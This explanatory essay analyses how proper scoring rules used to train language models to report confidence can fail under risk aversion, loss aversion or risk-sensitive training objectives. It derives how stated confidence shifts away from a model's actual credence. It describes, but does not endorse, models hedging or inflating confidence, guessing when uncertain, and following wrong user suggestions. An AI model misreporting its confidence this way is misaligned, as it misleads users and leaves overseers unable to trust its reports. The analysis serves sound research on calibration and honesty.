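# When rewarded confidence reports stop reflecting a model's actual credences

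## Why a scoring rule is supposed to make confidence reports honest

Developers can train a language model to attach a probability to each of its answers by rewarding that probability with a proper scoring rule. Such a rule compares the stated probability with what turned out to be true and gives the highest reward, on average, when forecasters state the probability they really hold. Meteorologists devised these rules for weather forecasts, and economists adopted them to get people to report their beliefs honestly. Economists also found that the rules guarantee honesty only from forecasters who care solely about the average reward. Forecasters who dislike or enjoy risk may do better by stating a different probability.

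Suppose a model has answered a question and assigns a probability of 0.9 to its answer being right. Its reward is 1 minus the squared gap between the probability it states and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stating 0.9 earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong, while stating 0.82 earns 0.9676 or 0.3276. The honest report earns 0.91 on average and the lower one 0.9036, so a model that maximises its average reward will state 0.9.

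Suppose the model states 0.82 anyway. It gives up about 0.02 of reward in the likely case to gain about 0.14 in the unlikely one, roughly as people do when they buy insurance. Someone who reads "0.82" cannot tell whether the model has a credence of 0.82, or has a credence of 0.9 and is hedging.

### Credence, report and calibration

A credence, written p, is the probability that a person or model actually assigns to a claim. A report, written r (or q when a model rates its own answer), is the probability that the person or model states. A report is honest when it equals p.

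The distinction between a reported confidence and an actual credence is harder to draw for a language model than for a person, because nobody is sure that a language model has credences. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, describe two views of what a credence is. Mentalists take it to be a real internal state that helps to cause behaviour. Behaviourists, who are common in microeconomics, take it to be whatever probability makes an agent's choices look like consistent maximisation of expected utility. Keeling and Street think it plausible that language models have credences in the mentalist sense, but find the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that a stated confidence does not directly reveal a credence, because a model generates text by random sampling and could have printed a different number.

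Later work gives that worry some support. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compared the stated confidence of 30 models with the probabilities implied by their raw output scores. On classification tasks, the average item-level correlation between the two was weak. This doesn't show that the reports are dishonest, because an output probability may not be the model's credence either. In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out that such probabilities measure uncertainty about wording, so a model can be sure of a claim and still give each of its many paraphrases a low probability. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that researchers understand little about how models produce their stated confidence, which might come from a real evaluation of the answer or only from the fluency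 with which the model wrote it.

Calibration is a different property, and it makes no mention of credences at all. It is agreement between reports and frequencies. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give, 80 out of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be correct. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the reports into bins (ten of equal width, say), take the gap in each bin between the average report and the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of reports in it:

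ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share correct in bin b − average report in bin b|

Zero is perfect. A model that states 0.82 on a thousand answers and gets 900 of them right has an ECE of 0.08.

A low ECE does not prove that a model's reports are honest. Suppose an overconfident model has a credence of 0.9 in answers that are right only 82% of the time. If hedging lowers its reports to 0.82, its ECE falls to zero, but every report misstates its credence. Lin and colleagues raise a related possibility, that a model could achieve calibration by imitating a calibrated person without sharing that person's beliefs. A model could also report its overall accuracy on every question, which would give it an ECE of zero but tell users nothing about which answers to distrust.

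Users need to know which answers to distrust. Guo and colleagues give the example of a diagnostic network that should hand control to a human doctor when its confidence is low. *BAS* (2026), a proposal for evaluating stated confidence by the decisions it supports, describes the general pattern, in which a decision-maker uses an answer only if the model's stated confidence is high enough for the risk at hand. If the threshold is 0.85 and a model with a credence of 0.9 reports 0.82, a good answer is sent for needless review. Exaggeration is worse. MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say “I’m not sure”* (2026), a university news article, points out that a model that says it is 95 percent sure but is right half the time gives users no signal to seek a second opinion.

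Honest confidence reports also matter to people who oversee AI systems. Lin and colleagues call a model honest if it can communicate what it represents internally and does not misrepresent it. They argue that such a model could tell humans about a misinformed or malign internal state in time for them to act. For that purpose, overseers need the model's actual credence, p, and not just calibrated numbers.

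Leading models still guess a great deal. In November 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), put the "hallucination rate" of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 59% at its maximum effort setting. The rate measures how readily a model guesses at factual questions when it does not know the answer. Only one other model scored higher for accuracy on the same test, so ignorance does not explain the guessing. When the firm launched the test, Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed the way people grade models. If a wrong answer scores no worse than a blank, a model should answer every question.

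### What makes a rule proper

A scoring rule changes the grading. It assigns a score S(r, x) to a report r once the outcome x is known, with x equal to 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The rule is proper if, for every credence p, no report has a higher expected score than r = p. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, give the definition in this form, with the score as a reward to maximise. They credit the word "proper" to Winkler and Murphy in 1968 and trace the idea back at least to Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, give priority to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". (They also write scores as penalties to minimise, as much of the recent literature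 does. The sign flips and nothing else changes.)

Two rules matter most here. The quadratic rule, or Brier score, is the one from the opening example:

S(r, x) = 1 − (r − x)²

Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For a reported probability r that a claim is true, the score is ln r if the claim is true and ln(1 − r) if it is false.

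That the quadratic rule rewards honesty takes three lines to prove. With credence p, the expected score of a report r is

p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)[1 − r²]
= 1 − p + 2pr − r²
= 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)²

The reporter can't change the term p(1 − p), which comes only from its uncertainty about the outcome. The last term is zero when r = p and positive otherwise, so the honest report is the only one that minimizes the expected penalty.

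The same line shows that a small departure from the actual credence reduces the expected reward very little. Reporting 0.82 when the credence is 0.9 lowers the average reward of 0.91 by 0.08 squared, or 0.0064. Because the expected score is almost flat near the actual credence, even a weak competing influence could move the report.

For the logarithmic rule, the expected score is p ln r + (1 − p) ln(1 − r). Its slope is p/r − (1 − p)/(1 − r), which is zero only at r = p, so this rule is strictly proper too. In practice, the two rules differ at the extremes, because a quadratic score always stays between 0 and 1, while a forecaster who reports 1 for a false claim gets a logarithmic score of minus infinity.

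Many sensible-looking rules fail the test. If the score is 1 minus the unsquared distance between report and outcome, a forecaster with a credence of 0.9 who reports r has an expected score of 0.1 + 0.8r. This is highest at r = 1, so the rule rewards claiming certainty. The zero-one score, which depends only on whether the report fell on the correct side of one half, is a milder failure. *Comparing Sequential Forecasters* (2021) classes it as proper but not strictly proper. An honest report gets the best expected score, but reports of 0.6 and 0.9 always score the same.

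For a fixed report r, the expected score plotted against the credence p is a straight line. The expected score of an always-honest reporter is a curve (for the quadratic rule, 1 − p + p², which sags in the middle), and each line touches that curve at p = r and lies below it elsewhere. Gneiting and Raftery, generalising earlier results by McCarthy and Savage, prove that convex curves of this kind generate essentially all proper rules. A designer can therefore choose from infinitely many rules, which differ in how heavily they punish errors in different parts of the scale.

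### From forecasters to trained models

In reinforcement learning, a language model is a policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every output it might produce for a given prompt. The training algorithm samples some outputs, scores them with a reward function, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Over many rounds, this raises the average reward. The standard reward for reasoning tasks is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, so a guess with a one-in-ten chance of being correct has an expected reward of 0.1, while admitting ignorance gets 0.

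To use a scoring rule, the trainer has the model write a confidence q next to its answer, checks the answer, and feeds q and the result into the rule. Lin and colleagues considered this approach more principled in 2022, but they trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on labelled examples of calibrated confidence because that was easier to implement. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning and added a quadratic score to the reward for correctness.

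The classical argument for scoring rules is about a person who already has a credence and decides what to report. For models, Damani and colleagues prove that their reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals the true probability that the answer is correct. That probability matches the model's credence only if the credence is accurate. If it isn't, training towards the true frequency may teach the model to state accurate numbers that don't reflect anything it believes.

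### Risk attitudes

Both arguments compare averages, but an agent may care about more than the average. Liu and Saona (2026) give an example in *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents*. An analyst believes a project has a 0.75 probability of success, and an investor pays for the analyst's forecast using the quadratic rule, scaled to a maximum of 100. The first two rows below are from the paper, and the third follows from the same formula.

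| Report | Payment if the project succeeds | Payment if it fails | Average at a credence of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 0.75 | 93.75 | 43.75 | 81.25 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 75 |

Analysts who agree about the project can still report different probabilities if their attitudes to risk differ. A risk-neutral analyst looks only at the last column and reports 0.75. A risk-averse analyst will accept a lower average for a narrower spread, and one who is averse enough prefers the sure 75 to a gamble that averages 81.25. A sufficiently risk-seeking analyst would take the 100-or-nothing gamble, although it too averages only 75.

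Economists describe these attitudes with a utility function u, which gives the value an agent places on each payment; the agent then maximises the average of u instead of the average payment. A straight line is risk neutrality, a concave curve (each extra unit adds less than the one before) is risk aversion, and a convex curve is risk seeking. A convenient family has constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA:

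u(z) = (1 − e^(−θz)) / θ

The coefficient θ equals −u″/u′, the curvature of u relative to its slope. It is positive when the agent is risk-averse and negative when the agent is risk-seeking. As θ approaches zero, u approaches the straight line z. "Constant" means that adding the same sum to every outcome never changes which gamble the agent prefers.

The size of θ depends on the unit of payment, as Liu and Saona stress. If the full 100 points count as one unit, the analyst prefers the sure 75 to the truthful report once θ passes about 2.3. If each point counts as one unit, the same threshold is about 0.023. A coefficient without a unit is therefore meaningless, which matters when comparing people paid in dollars with models rewarded on a scale from 0 to 1.

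Real reporters can also choose any number. Even an analyst who would take the sure 75 over the truthful gamble does better still with a report somewhere between 0.5 and 0.75, and any risk aversion, however mild, pulls the best report below 0.75. We can calculate how far it moves for a given curvature, but we need experiments to learn whether trained language models report in this way. The answer isn't obvious, since a model has no money to lose and the training algorithm optimizes average reward. If models do report this way, the next question is whether anyone can undo the distortion, either by inferring the credence from the report or by changing the reward, for instance to chances at a fixed prize.

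## Theory: how curved utility moves the best report

In Liu and Saona's example, a risk-averse analyst who gives a project a 0.75 chance of success maximizes expected utility by reporting a probability between 0.5 and 0.75. We can find the best report in that range by differentiating expected utility with respect to the report.

Under the quadratic rule, a report r earns S₁ = 1 − (1 − r)² if the claim is true and S₀ = 1 − r² if it is false. A reporter with credence p and utility function u chooses r to maximise

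p·u(S₁) + (1 − p)·u(S₀)

Raising the report a little adds to the score at the rate 2(1 − r) if the claim is true and subtracts from it at the rate 2r if the claim is false. The worth of these changes depends on the marginal utility u′, which is the value of a little extra score to someone who already has S₁ or S₀. At the best report, the expected gain and the expected loss cancel:

p(1 − r)·u′(S₁) = (1 − p)r·u′(S₀)

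Rearranging gives

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × u′(S₁)/u′(S₀)

The odds of the report equal the odds of the credence times the ratio of marginal utility if the claim is true to marginal utility if it is false. (A probability of 0.9 has odds of 9.) For a risk-neutral reporter, u′ is the same everywhere, so the ratio is 1 and r = p. A risk-averse reporter values extra score less when the score is already high. A report above one half scores higher if the claim is true, so the ratio is below 1 and the report is lower than the credence. Below one half, the ratio is above 1 and the report is higher than the credence. Risk aversion therefore pulls reports toward one half, and risk seeking pushes them toward 0 and 1.

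Winkler and Murphy showed this in 1970. Bickel (2007) reports in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules* that they illustrated it with quadratic and exponential utility functions. Kiefer (2016), in *Incentive-Compatible Elicitation of Quantiles*, states the odds condition for the quadratic rule but omits a minus sign from one of the scores. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller (2012), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Risk Aversion*, prove more generally that under any smooth proper rule that treats true and false symmetrically, the best report for an uncertain, risk-averse reporter lies strictly between one half and the credence, unless the credence is itself one half. Greater risk aversion at every level of reward moves the best report closer to one half.

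The same odds condition holds for other smooth proper rules because properness fixes the trade-off between the two scores. Honesty must be best for a risk-neutral reporter at every credence, so the gain from raising a report r if the event happens and the loss if it doesn't are always in the ratio (1 − r) to r. Curvature affects the condition only through u′. *Comonotonic Proper Scoring Rules to Measure Ambiguity and Subjective Beliefs* (Kothiyal, Spinu and Wakker, 2011) derives the condition for asymmetric rules too. The condition implies that risk aversion moves a report toward the point where both outcomes give the same reward. That point is one half under the quadratic rule, but it can be elsewhere with other rewards.

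### The quadratic rule with constant risk aversion

With CARA utility, u′(z) = e^(−θz). The two quadratic scores differ by S₁ − S₀ = 2r − 1, so the ratio of marginal utilities is e^(−θ(2r − 1)). Taking logarithms, and writing logit p for the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), we get

logit r = logit p − θ(2r − 1)

Here θ refers to scores between 0 and 1. Because r appears on both sides, solving for the report requires numerical methods. Bickel, who derives the equivalent condition for any number of outcomes, doubts that people could reliably solve it without a computer.

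For a credence of 0.9, the best report is about 0.825 at θ = 1 and about 0.957 at θ = −1. The hedged report of 0.82 in the opening example is best at a θ of about 1.06. The analyst with a credence of 0.75 starts to prefer the sure payment to the truthful gamble at a θ of roughly 2.3, where the analyst's best report is about 0.63.

For small θ, the report differs from the credence p by about θp(1 − p)(2p − 1). This approximation comes from a new calculation, not from the literature. The difference is largest near credences of 0.21 and 0.79, where it is slightly less than 0.1θ, so a θ of 0.1 moves the report by at most about 0.01.

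How much curvature matters in practice depends on the size of the scores relative to the reporter's risk tolerance. Bickel scaled the rules so that a report of one half earns 0 and full confidence in the truth earns 1. On that scale, the distortions stayed below 0.04 when the risk tolerance (the reciprocal of the CARA coefficient) was 10, and reached about 0.2 when it was 1. Bickel concludes that curvature usually does little harm, but also cites a 1971 calculation by Murphy and Winkler in which a quadratic utility function lowered the best report for a credence of 0.9 by 0.2593, to about 0.64.

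Because θ depends on the unit of payment, shrinking every score has the same effect on a CARA reporter as shrinking θ, so reports become more honest as the stakes fall. Bickel cites a 1973 experiment by Jensen and Peterson that fits this prediction. Steeper scores tended to lower the probability people gave to the most likely statement, though the choice of scoring rule made little difference to their reports.

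But lower stakes do not help every risk-averse reporter. Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that scaling the scores leaves reports unchanged under constant relative risk aversion, of which square-root utility is an example. A reporter with such preferences ranks gambles the same way when all payments grow or shrink in proportion.

### From the report back to the credence

The formula is easier to use in reverse:

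logit p = logit r + θ(2r − 1)

Anyone who knows θ can recover the credence from the report. A report of 0.82 implies a credence of 0.90 at θ = 1, 0.94 at θ = 2 and 0.71 at θ = −1. Estimating θ requires other evidence, such as reports on events whose probabilities are known.

Inversion also requires that different credences lead to different reports. The right-hand side of the formula changes with r at the rate 1/(r(1 − r)) + 2θ, which is lowest at r = 0.5, where it equals 4 + 2θ. For any θ ≥ −2, the right-hand side therefore increases over the whole range of r, so each credence has its own best report.

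When θ is below −2, the best report is never near one half. This threshold is a new calculation, but Kothiyal and colleagues give an example with θ = −2.5 and a credence of exactly one half. A report of 0.5 would guarantee a score of 0.75, but a reporter this risk-seeking prefers a gamble. The best reports are 0.14 and 0.86, which are equally good. A slightly higher credence makes the upper report better, so no credence leads to a report between the two.

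In principle, the remaining reports can still be converted back into credences, but they lie very close together. At θ = −2.5, a credence of 0.6 becomes a report of about 0.93, and a credence of 0.9 becomes about 0.99. A little rounding or noise would erase most of that difference.

Strong risk aversion causes a similar problem near a credence of one half, where a small change in credence moves the report by only 2/(2 + θ) times as much. At θ = 8, a credence of 0.6 becomes a report of 0.52, and recovering the credence from the report magnifies any error in the report about fivefold.

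### The logarithmic rule

The logarithmic rule has a neater solution. The scores are ln r and ln(1 − r), so CARA marginal utility is r^(−θ) if the claim is true and (1 − r)^(−θ) if it is false. The odds condition becomes

r/(1 − r) = p/(1 − p) × (r/(1 − r))^(−θ)

and collecting the terms in r gives

logit r = logit p / (1 + θ)

Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller give this formula for risk-averse reporters. At θ = 1, the report's odds are the square root of the credence's odds, so a credence of 0.9 (odds of 9) becomes a report of 0.75 (odds of 3). If θ is known, multiplying the report's log-odds by 1 + θ recovers the credence's log-odds.

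The same formula holds for mild risk seekers, but at θ = −1 the denominator is zero. The utility of the score is then r − 1 if the claim is true and −r if it is false, so the reporter in effect maximises pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). That is the unsquared-distance score, which rewards claims of certainty. The best report is 1 for any credence above one half and 0 for any credence below it, and the same is true for every θ below −1. At that point no correction can recover more than which side of one half the credence was on. (Bickel's mathematical condition for risk seekers implies the same limit, although the sentence after it gets the direction wrong.)

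A possible score of minus infinity doesn't deter these reporters because a risk-seeking exponential utility function has a lower bound. However low the score goes, the loss of utility is finite.

At θ = 1, the report is 0.75 under the logarithmic rule and 0.825 under the quadratic rule, but this comparison is unfair to the logarithmic rule because its scores are more spread out. On Bickel's common scale, the logarithmic rule usually has the smallest maximum distortion. With a risk tolerance of 1 on that scale, a credence of 0.9 becomes a report of about 0.71 under the logarithmic rule and 0.68 under the quadratic one.

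Peysakhovich and Plagborg-Møller prove that when there are more than two answers, risk aversion compresses the ratios between the probabilities. This can push an individual probability past an equal share. In their example, a reporter with credences of 0.3, 0.05 and 0.65 and a risk-aversion coefficient of 1 is scored by the logarithmic rule. The best report for the first answer is 0.347, above the equal share of one third.

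The best report also depends on how the question is divided. A reporter with equal credences in three answers reports honestly when asked about all three, but moves its report from one third toward one half when asked only whether the first answer is right.

### A reward that also pays for being right

Damani and colleagues rewarded language models with a quadratic score plus a point for a correct answer. The point is needed because, with the quadratic score alone, a model could collect the full score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0.

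The extra point also changes how risk aversion acts on the stated confidence q. A correct answer now earns 2 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns 1 − q². These differ by 2q, so the odds condition with CARA utility becomes

logit q = logit p − 2θq

This formula is newly derived from the odds condition. The two outcomes give the same reward only at q = 0, so risk aversion lowers the best report below any credence strictly between 0 and 1 instead of pulling it toward one half. At θ = 1, a credence of 0.9 becomes a report of about 0.69, and a credence of 0.3 becomes a report of about 0.22. With the quadratic score alone, the credence of 0.3 would become a report of about 0.36.

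The table shows the best reports under each reward, calculated from the formulas above.

| Credence | Quadratic, θ = 1 | Quadratic, θ = −1 | Logarithmic, θ = 1 | Logarithmic, θ = −1 | Quadratic plus a point, θ = 1 | Quadratic plus a point, θ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.361 | 0.186 | 0.396 | 0 | 0.217 | 0.575 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | any report | 0.337 | 0.844 |
| 0.7 | 0.639 | 0.814 | 0.604 | 1 | 0.475 | 0.938 |
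| 0.9 | 0.825 | 0.957 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.693 | 0.985 |

With the extra point, a report can even fall on the opposite side of 50% from the model's credence. A risk-averse model with 70% credence in its answer reports less than 50%, and a risk-seeking model with 30% credence reports more than 50%. Neither happens under the quadratic score alone at these values of θ.

Insurance explains the result. A model that answers wrongly has already lost the point, and a low stated confidence pays off in exactly that case. A risk-averse model will therefore understate its confidence to soften the loss. The formula makes this visible if we split the last term in two:

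logit q = (logit p − θ) − θ(2q − 1)

The model gives the same report it would give under the quadratic score alone if its log-odds were lower by θ. At θ = 1, a model with a credence of 0.9 acts as though its credence were 0.77. The ordinary pull toward one half then lowers the report to 0.69.

Economists call this problem a stake in the event. An expert's wealth may depend on the event for reasons unrelated to the scoring rule, as it would if the analyst owned shares in the project. Kadane and Winkler analysed the problem in a 1988 article, which Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (1999) reprinted as the chapter *Separating Probability Elicitation from Utilities*.

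Kadane and Winkler show that curved utility distorts reports under a scoring rule even when the expert has no such stake, though this distortion disappears as the payments for reporting approach zero. When the expert does have a stake, curved utility can distort reports under all three procedures they study, including one that uses lotteries, which are otherwise immune to curved utility.

For a model, the stake is part of the reward itself. A correct answer is worth a point before the model states any confidence at all. If a correct answer is worth k points instead of one, the formula for a CARA reporter is

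logit q = logit p − θ(2q − 1) − θk

If a trainer gives the quadratic score less weight but keeps the point for a correct answer at full value, only the middle term shrinks. As that weight approaches zero, a model with θ = 1 and a credence of 0.9 still reports 0.77. Shrinking the whole reward reduces both distortions, at least for a CARA reporter.

Under mild risk aversion (small θ), the point also raises the largest distortion from about 0.1θ to about 0.3θ and moves it to credences near two thirds.

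Risk attitudes distort the model's stated confidence but not its choice of answer. At any stated confidence above zero, a correct answer earns more reward than a wrong one, so a model whose utility increases with reward does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

### Why some reporters say exactly one half

Under all the formulas so far, a risk-averse reporter gives different reports for different credences. People often don't, and experimenters find far more reports of exactly 0.5 than smooth risk aversion can explain. Under the quadratic rule, moving a report from 0.50 to 0.51 gains about 0.01 if the claim is true and loses about 0.01 if it is false. For small enough gambles, any smooth utility curve is practically a straight line, so a reporter whose credence is even slightly above 0.5 does better by reporting at least slightly more than 0.5.

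A kink in the reporter's preferences changes that. One source of a kink is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. If losses count λ times as much as gains, leaving 0.5 for a slightly higher report is worthwhile only when p exceeds λ(1 − p). Leaving it for a lower report requires 1 − p to exceed λp. Between these limits the reporter stays at 0.5, so the flat stretch runs from

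p = 1/(1 + λ) to p = λ/(1 + λ)

In *Lossed in translation*, Offerman and Palley (2015) derive these limits and a more general version that includes probability weighting. They take λ = 2.4 as a rough average of earlier estimates, which ranged from 1.58 to 3.18. At this value, the flat stretch covers credences from about 0.29 to 0.71.

In their example, a reporter has a credence of 0.7 and faces a quadratic rule scaled so that a report of 0.5 always earns 0. The truthful report earns either 0.64 or −0.96, averaging 0.16. If losses count 2.4 times as much as gains, the reporter values that gamble at −0.17 and prefers the sure 0. In the simplest version of the model, credences outside the range where 0.5 is the best report still shift toward 0.5. The report's odds are the credence's odds divided by the loss multiplier λ for credences above one half, and multiplied by λ for those below. A credence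 of 0.9 becomes a report of 0.79.

The result depends on what reporters count as a loss. Offerman and Palley assume that reporters compare their score with what they expected when they made the report. If reporters compared it with zero instead, a rule that pays only positive amounts would never produce a loss or a flat stretch. In Offerman and Palley's model, multiplying all the scores by a positive constant changes no report, so lower stakes would not help.

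Probability weighting can produce a flat stretch without loss aversion. In the rank-dependent theories that Kothiyal and colleagues use, people give the better of two outcomes a decision weight w(p) instead of its probability p, and give the worse outcome 1 − w(p). A pessimist underweights the better outcome.

A report above 0.5 does better if the claim is true, so raising the report from 0.5 is worthwhile only if w(p) is more than one half. Lowering it is worthwhile only if w(1 − p) is more than one half, because a report below 0.5 does better if the claim is false. For a pessimist with a credence near 0.5, both weights can be less than one half, and the best report is then 0.5. With the weighting function that Kothiyal and colleagues plot, this happens for credences from 0.43 to 0.57.

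When the best report is 0.5 for every credence in an interval, no correction curve can recover the exact credence from the report. Someone who reads "0.5" learns only that the credence lies somewhere in that interval.

Kothiyal and colleagues propose removing the kink by adding a constant to the score for a true claim. With one extra point under the quadratic rule, a true claim never scores less than a false one, so the ranking of the two outcomes never flips. This reward equals the quadratic score plus a point for a correct answer. The extra point distorts a risk-averse model's confidence, but it would also let a reader distinguish credences near one half. For a loss-averse reporter with a λ of 2.4, credences of 0.6 and 0.7 both produce a report of 0.5 under the quadratic score alone. A new calculation from the simplest version of Offerman and Palley's model gives reports of 0.38 and 0.49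 when the point is added.

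## Theory: what a risk attitude can mean for a trained model

Every formula for the best report starts from a utility function, which makes sense for people who are paid for their forecasts and value the money. A language model is not paid. During training, an algorithm uses the reward to adjust the model's weights and then discards it, and after training there is no reward.

A trained model could still give the same reports as a risk-averse or risk-seeking maximiser. That pattern is an as-if risk attitude, whatever causes it inside the model. Predicting or undoing it requires knowing the cause, and curvature could enter in three places.

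A trained model can have a risk attitude in three senses. First, the attitude may be built into the training objective. Standard algorithms raise the average reward, but a trainer can have the algorithm raise the average of a curved function of the reward instead, which requires no preferences in the model itself. Second, the model may bring a disposition to the task, learned from text by people who hedge and from earlier fine-tuning that may have favoured a cautious tone. Third, the model may represent its reward and want more of it, with each extra unit worth less (or more) to it than the last. Only this third kind of model resembles the reporter in the economists' theory.

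### The case for not worrying

Suppose the reward is the plain quadratic score, the algorithm raises its average, and a model with an accurate credence of 0.9 reports 0.825, as a CARA reporter with θ = 1 would. Whenever the model happens to report a number closer to 0.9, it scores slightly higher on average, and the algorithm makes that number more likely next time, whatever the model's attitude to risk. Enough training should therefore remove the shading on the training questions. People keep their risk aversion through an experiment because the experimenter doesn't directly change how they choose their reports after a low payment.

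Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give an exact form to this kind of selection. Let s measure some trait of an output, such as the confidence it states, and let ω be the factor by which a training update multiplies that output's probability. Then

change in the average of s = Cov(ω, s)

This is the Price equation from evolutionary biology without its second term, which is zero for any trait visible in the output itself. If updates favour high-scoring outputs and shaded reports score lower on average, the covariance is negative and shading declines.

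An experiment with a known right answer supports the argument. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on 9 million puzzle games. In these games a key usually opens a chest, and after it fails the player must either try it again or switch to a hammer. The scripted player in the training data split its choices according to the exact probability that the lock had changed, and the models learned to do the same. Reinforcement learning then weakened this learned hedging by moving the models towards whichever choice earned more reward. After one failure, when the key was still the better choice, the share of probability on the hammer fell from 22% to 10%. After two failures, when the hammer was better, its share rose from 56% to 77%.

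### How strongly training favours the honest number

If a model's credence is 0.9, reporting 0.825 lowers its expected quadratic score by only about 0.006. The score of an honest report has a standard deviation of about 0.24, roughly forty times as much. An algorithm would need about 3,000 samples of each report to estimate the difference in expected score with a standard error no larger than the difference itself. With the extra point for a correct answer that Damani and colleagues use, scores vary more and the number rises to about 17,000. The figures here and in the rest of this section are new calculations unless a source is named.

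Some real training runs are not much larger than that. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues used 102,400 attempts per run. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) generated 12,096 responses per run while training a model to answer or decline factual questions.

Small distortions are much harder to detect than large ones because the expected score lost by shading is the square of the gap between the report and the credence. Halving the gap therefore multiplies the number of samples needed by about sixteen. Distinguishing a report of 0.87 from one of 0.9 takes roughly 130,000 samples of each. Scoring both reports on the same answers would remove much of this noise, because the shared luck would cancel, and 64 answers would be enough for the original comparison. But ordinary training compares whole outputs, each with its own answer, so the luck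 doesn't cancel.

Noise alone does not defeat the argument, because a weak but consistent pressure adds up, but a competing pressure can outweigh it. Under the reward with the extra point, turning a wrong answer into a right one gains 1.65 to 1.8, about 300 times what honesty gains. So if hedged confidence reports tend to accompany slightly better answers, selection can favour hedging. At a baseline accuracy of 90%, an extra 0.4 percentage points is enough for a report of 0.825 to earn more than a report of 0.9.

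Soubki and colleagues observed this kind of side effect in a small Qwen model trained on arithmetic. The reward depended only on correctness, but the prompts included another person's suggested answer. Models whose training suggestions were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. For confidence reports, the effect should be temporary, because careful reasoning followed by an honest number would receive more reward than either alone, but training may end before the model learns to combine them.

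Some trainers also add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the penalty has weight k, the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor proportional to e^(reward/k). At k = 0.05, this raises the probability of reporting 0.9 relative to 0.825 by only 12%, so most of the original shading would survive even perfect optimisation. At k = 0.001, it multiplies that relative probability by about 280, and the shading would almost disappear.

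Training also can't reinforce a behaviour until the model samples it. In experiments by Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues, when the right switch appeared in at most 1 in 232 decisions in the data, none of 90 runs learned it, and reinforcement learning made it rarer. With four to eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it. A model that almost never states a confidence above 0.85 could get stuck in the same way. A graded score makes this less likely, because training can reward a move from 0.80 to 0.82 before the model ever tries 0.9.

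### Where the argument runs out

Even if training makes the model's reports match its accuracy on the training questions, the model may still be risk-averse. Suppose it starts as a CARA reporter with θ = 1 and its answers are right 90% of the time. Training could bring its reports to 0.9 by removing the risk aversion, or by leaving it in place and raising the model's credence to 0.95, which a reporter with θ = 1 would report as 0.9. Both outcomes earn the same reward, but in the second, the inflated credence and the risk aversion may stop cancelling out when the subject or the scoring rule changes.

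The algorithm compares reports only on questions it has sampled. On an unfamiliar question, the report depends on how the model generalises, and habits that score equally well in training may produce different reports. The model's dispositions before reinforcement learning could matter a good deal. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* studies how such starting points affect what training reinforces, including "rich-get-richer" effects.

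A scoring rule that appears only in the prompt is the clearest exception. A user can tell a model that it will lose points in proportion to its squared error, but a bad report doesn't lead to any update of the model's weights. The model must work out the best confidence to report from the description, and may respond as the people in its training data would. Tests that ask models to choose between described gambles also measure risk attitudes toward incentives that exist only in the prompt.

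### Objectives that are risk-sensitive on purpose

Some trainers deliberately add curvature to the objective. The methods below were not designed to elicit confidence, so how each would affect a scoring-rule reward is inferred from its formula rather than from experiments.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Sensitive RL for Alleviating Exploration Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, wanted models to try more varied solutions. Ordinary training tends to settle on solutions that a model already favours. For each prompt, they replace the average reward E[R] with

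(1/β) ln E[e^(βR)]

As β approaches zero this becomes the average, and as β grows it approaches the reward of the best sample. On a toy problem with 100 options, they started a policy near an option worth 0.6. Training on the average stayed there, while training with β of 4 or more found the option worth 1. For language models they tested β at 0, 2, 4 and 8 and recommend 2. (They also leave out group normalisation, which introduces a bias of its own.)

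For a single prompt, maximising this objective is the same as maximising expected CARA utility with θ = −β. At the recommended β = 2, a model that does so would report a credence of 0.6 as 0.87. With the extra point for a correct answer, it would report a credence of 0.3 as 0.95. At β = 4 or 8, θ is below −2, so it would never report a confidence near one half.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, bend the objective the other way, to prevent rare but seriously harmful outputs. They use conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction α of outcomes:

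CVaR_α(Z) = E[Z | Z ≤ VaR_α(Z)]

Here VaR_α(Z) is the value below which a fraction α of outcomes falls, and Z is the reward minus a penalty for departing from the starting model. Earlier methods fixed α during training. Liu and colleagues train one model at many values of α and let the user choose one later. On a safety benchmark with α = 0.2, their 70-million-parameter model scored 8.54, almost as high as the 8.58 scored by a model trained only for that level. The untrained model scored only 0.98 when its prompt described the risk level.

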